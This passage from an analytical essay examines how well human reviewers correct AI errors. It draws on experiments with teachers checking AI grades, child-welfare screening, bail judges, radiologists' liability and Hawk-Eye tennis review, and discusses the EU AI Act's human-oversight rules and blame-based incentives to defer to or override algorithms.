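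The call workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had done the job without the tool, so they knew how to interpret the original records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. The workers still investigated more than half of the cases that the screen wrongly showed as mandatory. Below the highest range of displayed scores, they did not as clearly tend to discount scores that were too high. The study had no faulty scores from a human source, so it can't show whether the workers would have corrected a colleague's errors more often.

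### The same wrong grade under two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests the second premise directly by attaching different labels to identical errors. Each of 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece saw a student's answers to an exercise in a subject close to their own, together with a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given this grade and others that an AI grading system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

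The grade of 5 was always wrong. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed the teacher which ones the student had answered correctly. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Because the list made the error easy to see, the experiment mostly tested whether teachers would correct it, not whether they could find it.

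The main measure, the "grading fairness gap", is the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair grade:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either version, and one who entered the fair grade would have a gap of 0. A larger gap therefore means a smaller correction, unless the teacher overshoots the fair grade. The table shows the average gaps. The adjusted difference accounts for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics.

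| Grade of 5 was | Fair grade | Gap, colleague label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. The reported 22% comes from these harsh grades and is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the gap of 1.38 under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 14%. On the adjusted figures, the increase could plausibly be from about 8% to 36%. Changing the fair grade by a point in either direction did not alter the finding.

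When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions, but the interval for lenient grades is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

Corrections were also incomplete under both labels. On average, teachers removed 54% of a colleague's harsh error and 47% of the AI's. They removed only 36% of a colleague's lenient error and 40% of the AI's, even though they could see from the list that four of the five answers were wrong. The paper's summary says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", but most of the error remained under both labels. The 5 strongly influenced teachers whoever had supplied it, and the AI label somewhat strengthened that influence in the harsh version.

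Some press accounts misreported the finding. Teachers intervened less when an AI had been harsh, but Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, took the larger gap to mean that they intervened more. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes the direction correctly. Its headline is misleading, though, because teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, even as they relied more on its harsh grades.

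#### Which teachers the label affected most

The AI label increased the gap for harsh grades most among teachers who specialised in the humanities (by 0.53 points), said they were good with technology (0.49), were under 51 (0.46) or had a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, and those with less education or less confidence in technology. A school that chose its most technologically confident teachers to check an AI's grades might therefore choose those who would defer to it most.

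That inference is tentative because the estimates for some groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. The figures also measure how much the label changed each group's corrections, not which group left the largest errors overall.

#### Why the label mattered

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the AI's harsh grade closer to 5 because they saw a strict AI as competent and accountable, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the label's effect. In separate statistical analyses, the AI's perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and its perceived responsibility for 47%. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) But teachers reportedly rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions. If that is right, they cannot have deferred to the AI because they thought it more able than a colleague.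 Teachers also gave these ratings after entering their grades, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying those grades.

Correction was probably easier in the experiment than it is at work. Teachers had one exercise to grade and a list of which answers were right, whereas a teacher with 90 essays has no such list and less patience. Goulas and colleagues note that uncertainty, time pressure and tiredness could make reviewers rely more on an AI or more on their own judgement. They have registered a follow-up experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

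### What unequal correction costs

A simple calculation shows why the label can matter even when the AI is as accurate as people are:

errors left = cases × error rate × (1 − share of errors corrected)

Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases, and 10% of the first decisions are wrong whether a person or an AI makes them. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors they believe a person made and 45% of those they believe an AI made. Of the 100 errors, 40 remain after review if people made the first decisions, and 55 remain if the AI did.

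The AI would have to make no more than about 73 errors in its first decisions to match the people after review. An AI that made 80 errors would beat people in a test of first decisions, but 44 errors would remain after review, compared with 40 for the people. An organisation that compares only first decisions could therefore choose the option that leaves more errors after review.

Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose they do this to 3% of the 900 correct decisions when a person made them but only 1% when the AI did. That adds 27 errors to the 40 left in the people's decisions and 9 to the 55 left in the AI's, so the AI's decisions end up with slightly fewer errors (64 versus 67). Goulas and colleagues never showed teachers a correct grade, so their experiment shows that the AI label can lead reviewers to leave more of one kind of error uncorrected, but not whether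 it makes review less accurate overall.

### Learning from outcomes

The third premise depends on reviewers finding out how their decisions turned out, which they often don't. If a call worker decides against an investigation, no social worker visits the family, and the call worker may never learn what happened to the child. A student with an unfairly low grade may accept it without telling the grader. People who get no feedback have little to learn from, as Jones and colleagues' experiments with language models showed.

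Outcomes can also mislead people who see them. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each, and the final score depended on the whole series of decisions.

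Players who had been taking risks were much more likely to change strategy after a bad game than after a good one. Players also tended to become more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = .043). There was no clear difference after milder results (p = .135).

The stronger reaction to losses is not necessarily a bias, because it makes sense to change a losing strategy more often than a winning one. A more serious problem is that scores are a poor measure of the quality of the advice. Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the hard games, and scores were generally higher in the easy games. A player who judged the advisers by results would have tended to trust the worse ones more. The same can happen at work if the better AI gets the hardest cases.

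### Tracing a failure to its source

The same game tested the fourth premise. Scores depended mostly on when players sent aircraft to defend, and less on the timing of attacks. The most successful approach was to send defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. A player who had lost by following both advisers should therefore usually have changed how they defended.

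Instead, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their loss on having too few aircraft in reserve and saw delaying the attack as the obvious remedy. If so, players kept following the advice that had made them lose while correcting advice that mattered less.

The evidence for this has several weaknesses. Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from what they changed, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players explained their reasoning. The "best" strategy was the one that happened to score best in these games. The sample was small. Every adviser was an AI, so the results do not show that people misidentify the cause more often with AI advisers than with human ones. The difficulty may come from having several advisers and only one result, which arrives late.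 Parakh and Feigh cite work by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso that suggests another obstacle. Users tended to share responsibility for good outcomes with the AI but to attribute bad ones to one party, sometimes the AI and sometimes the person.

The Allegheny fault shows how easily an investigation could go wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of real information about families. A manager who saw only a bad score might have blamed the statistical model and bought a new one, which would have received the same zeros. Another might have blamed the call workers for trusting the score.

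### Overreacting to one visible failure

When people blame the AI itself for a failure, they may stop using it for cases it handles better than they do. Suppose an office gives 1,000 cases a year to an AI that gets 2% of them wrong. After one error harms a client and reaches the newspapers, the managers move 500 cases to staff who get 6% wrong. The expected number of errors in those 500 cases rises from 10 to 30.

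The managers learned almost nothing about the AI's accuracy from the news story. The AI had already made 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so under the updating rule described earlier, one more raises its estimated error rate from 2% to about 2.1% (21 in 1,001). The estimate would reach 6% only after 43 errors in a row. The managers would have better reason to move the cases if the failure revealed a fault that would affect many other cases, as in Allegheny, but then they should look for the fault before deciding which cases to move.

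Review only partly reduces the damage. If reviewers correct 60% of human errors and 45% of AI errors, as in the earlier example, moving the 500 cases from the AI to people raises the number of errors left after review from 5.5 to 12. If the managers had left the cases with the AI and persuaded reviewers to correct its errors as often as they corrected people's, 4 would have remained.

In this office, people correct the AI too little before the failure and abandon it too readily afterwards. The first reaction can contribute to the second, because each error that reviewers let through could cause a public failure. The experiments provide some evidence for each reaction separately, but none followed the same reviewers through both. People also often regain their trust soon after an error, so some organisations may return to the AI before abandoning it has done them much harm.

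### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human review for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
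- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

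These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already in use by those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

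Article 14 mainly supports the first premise by helping reviewers notice errors, and it gives them the power to act on those errors. It does not require reviewers to find out how their decisions turned out, and it does not address the possibility that they correct an AI's errors less often than a person's. The Greek teachers could see which answers were right and could enter any grade, but the label still affected what they did.

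The requirement to make reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement is hard to enforce, and that by focusing on AI providers, the law pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An employer who gives reviewers 30 seconds per case can undo what the provider's training materials taught them. Experiments on awareness have had mixed results. Information about AI errors made people more likely to report noticing some, but Peters and Scharlau found that telling people to remain sceptical barely changed how much wrong advice they accepted.

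### Green's criticism and the replies

Green (2021) makes a more general case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green reviewed 41 policy documents and criticises all three approaches found in them: 20 documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

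An agency can easily evade a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone to approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Reviewers who have real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and they have often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. The documents that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, and the safeguards they suggest, such as giving reviewers the authority to override, are often already in place where these problems occur.

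Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes people feel safe about adopting a flawed algorithm and lets the vendors and officials who chose it escape responsibility. This part of the argument holds even if reviewers help somewhat, as long as officials expect more of them than they can deliver. Goulas and colleagues' results make that plausible.

The Allegheny study is the best counterevidence, and Green acknowledges it as an exception. It shows that experienced staff with independent information can compensate for many of an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that departing from a score is not always a mistake, since the score covers only part of what a call worker has to consider. Some overrides that look harmful in court statistics may also rest on facts the algorithm did not have, although that would not easily explain the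 racial differences.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that critics and supporters both need a clearer idea of what effective oversight is. It proposes that reviewers need four things: causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what follows from it; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and the situation; self-control, so that they can act on their own judgement; and intentions that fit the role. These conditions explain much of the evidence. For example, a clerk who must approve a case every 30 seconds formally has causal power but has too little time to gain epistemic access.

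The Greek teachers are a harder case because they had the power and information to change the grade, and there is no obvious reason to doubt their intentions. If they failed one of the four conditions, it was presumably self-control, and an employer would struggle to tell in advance which reviewers have enough of it. If they met all four, the conditions do not guarantee that reviewers will treat an AI's errors as they treat a person's. Measuring the share of known errors that reviewers correct would be a more direct test, but Article 14 sets no minimum for that share.

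In Green's evidence, teachers who saw the AI label still removed almost half of the harsh error, so their review was much better than letting the grade stand. The stronger objection to human review is that reviewers may do harm when the AI is right. *AI Consilium* cites a 2024 trial in which giving doctors access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. If an AI is already more accurate than its reviewers, an organisation has to show that review improves the results.

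### Hiding the source from reviewers

If the AI label changes what reviewers correct, an organisation could remove the label. In source-blind review, the reviewer sees a proposed grade or diagnosis without learning whether a person or an AI produced it. The reviewer cannot deliberately treat the two differently, so source-blind review would be the most direct way to make the second premise true.

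Removing the AI label would not make the corrections accurate, however. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the grade still left 46% of the harsh error and 64% of the lenient one. An unlabelled 5 would probably have influenced them about as much. Reviewers could reduce this influence by recording their own answer before they see the proposed one. This kind of independent judgement protected families in Allegheny, but it takes about as long as deciding the case without AI.

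Blind review is also difficult when the output is more than a number. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared 18 pairs of exposure hierarchies, which are ranked lists of feared situations for a patient to face in therapy. In each pair, ChatGPT had written one list and an expert had written the other. The raters identified the AI's list in only 17 of 54 attempts, significantly worse than guessing. One rater was right just once in 18 attempts. Chance would rarely produce such a low score, so this rater could probably tell the two kinds of list apart but mistook the AI's for the expert's. Reviewers who are not told the source may therefore still form a firm belief about it, and a mistaken belief could influence their corrections as much as a label would.

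Hiding the source also removes useful information. A lawyer who knows a language model drafted a brief can check that every case it cites exists, which would be a waste of time with most colleagues' drafts. If the AI gets 2% of cases wrong and the staff 6%, reviewers with limited time should spend more of it on the staff's decisions. If they find an error that an AI is likely to repeat, they need to know which other decisions came from the same system. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias, which would be difficult if they couldn't tell which output was the system's.

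An organisation could divide these tasks. Reviewers of individual cases would not see the source. A separate team would see it, look for repeated errors and decide which kinds of case need closer checking. This would suit grades and risk scores better than long documents, and it depends on the second team having enough outcomes to learn from. Before doing this, the organisation could test whether its staff have the same problem as the Greek teachers. It could plant cases with known errors, tell reviewers at random that an AI or a colleague was responsible, and count the corrections under each label. The planted cases should also include correct decisions, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them under each label.

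## How expected blame changes the choice to override or defer

A reviewer who thinks an AI is wrong and has the authority to override it may still defer, because she expects more trouble if her own decision goes badly than if the AI's does. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI's recommendation. One thought a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

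Clinicians have some reason to fear blame whether they follow an AI or override it. A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

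### A model of expected blame

Suppose a reviewer cares only about blame, and people blame her only when her decision turns out badly. She then compares two quantities:

expected blame for following = chance of error if following × blame for following

expected blame for overriding = chance of error if overriding × blame for overriding

Suppose an AI recommends one treatment and a doctor prefers another. In patients like hers, the AI's treatment fails 40% of the time and the doctor's fails 30% of the time. The hospital gives her 40 points of blame if she follows its AI and the treatment fails, but 70 if she overrides the AI and her own treatment fails. Her expected blame is 16 points for following (0.40 × 40) and 21 for overriding (0.30 × 70), so she defers, even though this leads to about 10 more failed treatments per 100 patients. Overriding would carry less expected blame only if her treatment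 failed less than about 23% of the time.

The balance reverses if people blame doctors more for following a machine. If a failed treatment brings 70 points of blame for following and 40 for overriding, the doctor's expected blame is 28 for following and 12 for overriding. She overrides, which happens to be better for her patients. But if the AI's treatment failed 30% of the time and hers failed 40%, she would still override (16 against 21), and her patients would do worse. Avoiding blame reliably leads to the more accurate choice only when both kinds of error bring the same blame.

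Reviewers can also defer for reasons unrelated to blame. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that the effort of working out an answer is enough. In its model, a person accepts the AI's advice if

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the gain from a right answer and β is the loss from a wrong one. If λ is 2 and both γ and β are 10, someone who would be right 75% of the time accepts advice from any AI that is right at least 65% of the time. Deference alone is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer fears blame. Overriding a better AI is more telling, because saving effort cannot explain it, although overconfidence can.

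### How jurors and doctors judge the choice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked Americans to judge a doctor who treated a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. The 1,356 participants who passed comprehension checks rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

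*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to a jury. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, arranged by the dose the patient received.

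| Participants | Standard dose, AI advised it | Standard dose, AI advised the other | Large dose, AI advised it | Large dose, AI advised the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but their other figures show that 6.07 is right.)

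In 2020, a doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose that was, and 0.68 points higher when she gave the standard dose. Rejecting a recommendation for the standard dose therefore lowered her rating by 1.90 points. When the AI recommended the large dose, the two effects conflicted. The doctor who refused that advice scored 0.54 points lower than the one who accepted it, although legal scholars had warned that doctors would protect themselves by refusing unusual advice.

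The newer American ratings have the same pattern, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, but the researchers also reworded the question. In all three newer samples, participants rated a doctor higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, but their ratings did not differ significantly between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. So doctors receive extra blame for overriding an AI mainly when it recommends standard care, which could discourage them from departing from that care for the rare patient who needs something else.

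Some of this extra blame may be deserved. The hospital used the AI routinely and regulators had approved it, so its recommendation was evidence about the right dose, and a doctor needs a good reason to disregard evidence. The story also had no human adviser, and a doctor who ignored a senior colleague might have been blamed just as much. That is plausible because Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI advisers in how people divided responsibility when the decision maker defied the advice. Because the patient came to harm in every version, neither study can show whether people would praise a doctor for a successful override.

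### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When an AI had missed it too, the jurors sided with the patient about half the time, according to Brown University. That fell to a third when the researchers told jurors the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. If an AI's all-clear is rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, so the radiologist's miss is easier to excuse.

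Bernstein also expects that telling jurors the AI's error rates will help radiologists who miss something the AI flagged. The relevant rate here is the share of the AI's flags that are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half of them are normal. A good radiologist must override it 50 times, and will occasionally override a correct flag. Jurors who hear only that the AI was right about this patient may think she ignored an AI that is almost never wrong.

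*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, presented 282 participants with a case in which the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it once without the AI and again with it. Participants sided with the patient 75% of the time when she read the scan once and 53% when she read it twice (p = .0002).

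This is good evidence that people judge how a reviewer reached a decision as well as how it turned out, since the error and the injury were identical. Reading the scan first probably made the radiologist's disagreement with the AI look like an independent judgement instead of carelessness. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes the result as a penalty for doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI's finding, which can't be right because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. The article adds that 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Everyone in the follow-up read about a radiologist who used AI, so that figure must come from other participants and is only a rough guide to whether the double reading removed the whole penalty.

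These studies used questionnaires, whereas a real jury would hear from opposing experts. Still, *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a legal commentary, argues that liability is likely to influence whether physicians follow AI advice. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the settlement depends partly on what a jury would probably have decided.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

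Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied whether a recommendation changes real decisions when it gives the decision maker no new information. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and within minutes the judge decided whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. The officer could also report whether the defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing a court date was low, moderate or high. The rating came from a checklist, far simpler than current AI, that gave points for factors such as earlier convictions.

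In June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Judges have a strong reason to be strict, because everyone can see when someone they released commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have behaved well. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending, and the judge would receive 100 points of blame if he were released and did so. The expected blame for releasing him is 20 points. Setting money bail would bring 15 points of blame from complaints about needless detention, so the judge sets it. If a recommendation to release lowers the blame for a bad release to 60 points, the expected blame drops to 12, and the judge releases the same defendant on the same evidence.

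Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. High-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, had no similar change.

The recommendation caused only part of this increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases and looking only at defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised the share of lenient decisions from 16% by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk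 factors. The risk level can have given judges little new information about these defendants, since their low risk was already obvious.

These results are strong evidence that recommendations affect decisions beyond the information they carry. They are weaker evidence that judges wanted protection from blame, a motive Albright did not measure. Judges may have felt bound by the wishes of the legislature that passed the law. Some may have concluded from the recommendation that moderate risk was low enough for release. Others may have accepted it to avoid having to give a reason. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes the mechanism more cautiously, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include all of these explanations.

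The effect may also have little to do with machines. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines in which officials' arithmetic errors made recommendations too high or too low, and the mistaken recommendations affected the sentences. To find out whether an algorithm protects a decision-maker from blame better than a committee does, a researcher would have to present the same recommendation as coming from an algorithm in some cases and a committee in others.

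Fear of blame does not decide every case. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes bail judges who overrode 54% of an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, even though releasing someone against such advice should expose a judge to the most blame. They overrode only 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants.

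### Tennis umpires under machine review

Tennis line umpires call balls in or out without seeing the data from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Since 2006, players at many professional tournaments have been able to challenge these calls and have them checked against Hawk-Eye. If Hawk-Eye contradicts the umpire, the call changes and a large screen shows the mistake to the whole stadium.

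Correcting a mistaken "in" call usually settles who won the point, but correcting a mistaken "out" call is more awkward because the players broke off the rally when they heard it. The chair umpire then has to choose between giving one player the point and having them play it again, and either choice can start another argument.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, first circulated in 2024 and revised in November 2026) compares 109 men's matches from before challenges were introduced with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could also count the errors that no player challenged. The table shows how error rates changed, after adjusting for differences between the matches.

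| Calls | Change in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Balls up to 20 mm out ("in" is the mistake) | +8.6 |
| Balls up to 20 mm in ("out" is the mistake) | −4.1 |
| All balls within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 |
| Serves within 20 mm of the line | +7.3 |
| Shots other than serves, within 100 mm of the line | −2.3 |

Umpires became more willing to call close balls in. As a result, they made more mistaken "in" calls, which are easy to put right, and fewer mistaken "out" calls, which start arguments. Challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so an umpire who only wanted to avoid corrections would have called more balls out. At those rates, calling a doubtful ball in is the safer choice only if the umpire finds a corrected "out" call at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as a corrected "in" call.

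Umpires also adjusted during matches. They called more close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call, and fewer in after a challenge overturned an "in" call. The first shift was about 9 percentage points larger.

Umpires may instead have learned from the replays to correct a visual bias. Research on vision suggests that people tend to see fast balls as landing out, and before the change umpires called in only 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line, compared with 49% afterwards. But learning should have reduced errors on the closest serves, where they increased. A tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, which would have been another explanation.

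Tournaments adopted the system at different dates and not at random, which weakens the evidence. When Almog and colleagues limited the analysis to tournaments they could observe both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = .152). They also acknowledge that they can't separate a reaction to machine review from a reaction to any review. Human reviewers who could overturn calls in front of a full stadium might have had the same effect. Almog and colleagues cite two studies of a challenge system that American baseball introduced in 2026, which found that umpires there also changed their decisions in response to challenges.

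### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

The main objection to this account is that people take more care when they have to answer for their mistakes, so the prospect of blame should improve review. The tennis study offers some support for this objection. Umpires showed no sign of relaxing because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors, and they made fewer mistakes on balls that landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported a lower overall error rate, but that improvement is no longer significant in the 2026 version.

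In the expected-blame model, closer scrutiny increases the blame for every error, which is a reason to work harder, but it does not remove the difference between the two kinds of blame. If scrutiny doubles both amounts in the first example, the doctor's expected blame is 32 for following and 42 for overriding. She still defers, since overriding now adds 10 to her expected blame instead of 5.

Which effect matters more should depend on whether extra care can improve the decision. Shots other than serves travelled at an average of 83 km/h, and umpires seem to have become more accurate on them, although the evidence is modest. Serves averaged 150 km/h, which leaves less time for extra care to help, and umpires made more errors than before on the serves that landed closest to the line.

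Elections offer another test of whether expected blame affects deference. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of rearrest and missed court dates hardly changed, so the extra deference did little for public safety.

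Scrutiny can also push people away from an AI. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people ignored an AI's recommendations because of how following them would look, even though nobody's opinion of them affected their pay. In another experiment, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Scrutiny had opposite effects on the judges and the workers, as the model predicts if voters blame judges for ignoring a warning and employers think less of workers who need help.

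#### Judging the process

Whether accountability helps depends on what reviewers have to answer for. Outcome accountability means judging them by how their decisions turned out. Process accountability means judging them by how they reached those decisions, for example whether they examined the evidence themselves and had a good reason for their choice.

Suppose the hospital in the first example gives a doctor 20 points of blame for a failed treatment if she weighed the evidence properly and 70 if she did not, whether or not she followed the AI. A careful doctor's expected blame is 8 for following (0.40 × 20) and 6 for overriding (0.30 × 20), so she overrides, which is the better choice for the patient. Outcome accountability would also lead her to override if the hospital blamed her equally for a failure after following and a failure after overriding, but the ratings from jurors and physicians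 suggest that people often don't. Judging outcomes also introduces outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly.

The double-reading experiment suggests that jurors will give credit for a good process, at least when they hear about it. But the radiologist who read the scan twice was just as wrong as the one who read it once. The danger is that a hospital could introduce double readings because they impress juries, and radiologists could hurry through the first one. Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends for clinicians, has the same weakness if nobody checks whether the reasons are good. None of these studies measured whether judging reviewers by their process makes their decisions more accurate.

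#### Recording correct overrides

An organisation that investigates only failures will have a record of every override that went wrong but none of those that went right. If a doctor overrides the AI for 100 patients and 30 of the treatments fail, each failure can lead to a complaint that she ignored the system, while nobody complains about the other 70. Her manager also needs to know that about 40 of the 100 would have failed under the AI's plan, and can learn this only by comparing her patients' results with those of similar patients who received the treatment the AI recommended.

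Even a little credit for successful overrides would change her choice. If each one earned her 8 points, her expected blame for overriding would fall from 21 to 15.4, just below the 16 for following the AI. But the credit should depend on whether her overrides improve results on average, rather than on each success, because many of those patients would also have recovered on the AI's treatment.

A fair record will not always show that overriding was better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better. If a court blamed all its judges equally for overrides that went wrong, it would discourage the few who improve on the algorithm from overriding it.

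Good records are easiest to keep when the correct answer becomes known regardless of what the reviewer decides. Hawk-Eye records where the ball landed even if nobody challenges the call, and a later scan can confirm a bleed that the AI or the radiologist missed. This is harder for bail decisions, because a court never learns how a defendant it kept in jail would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to estimate the quality of judges' overrides, and a supervisor could not have done this from a list of complaints.
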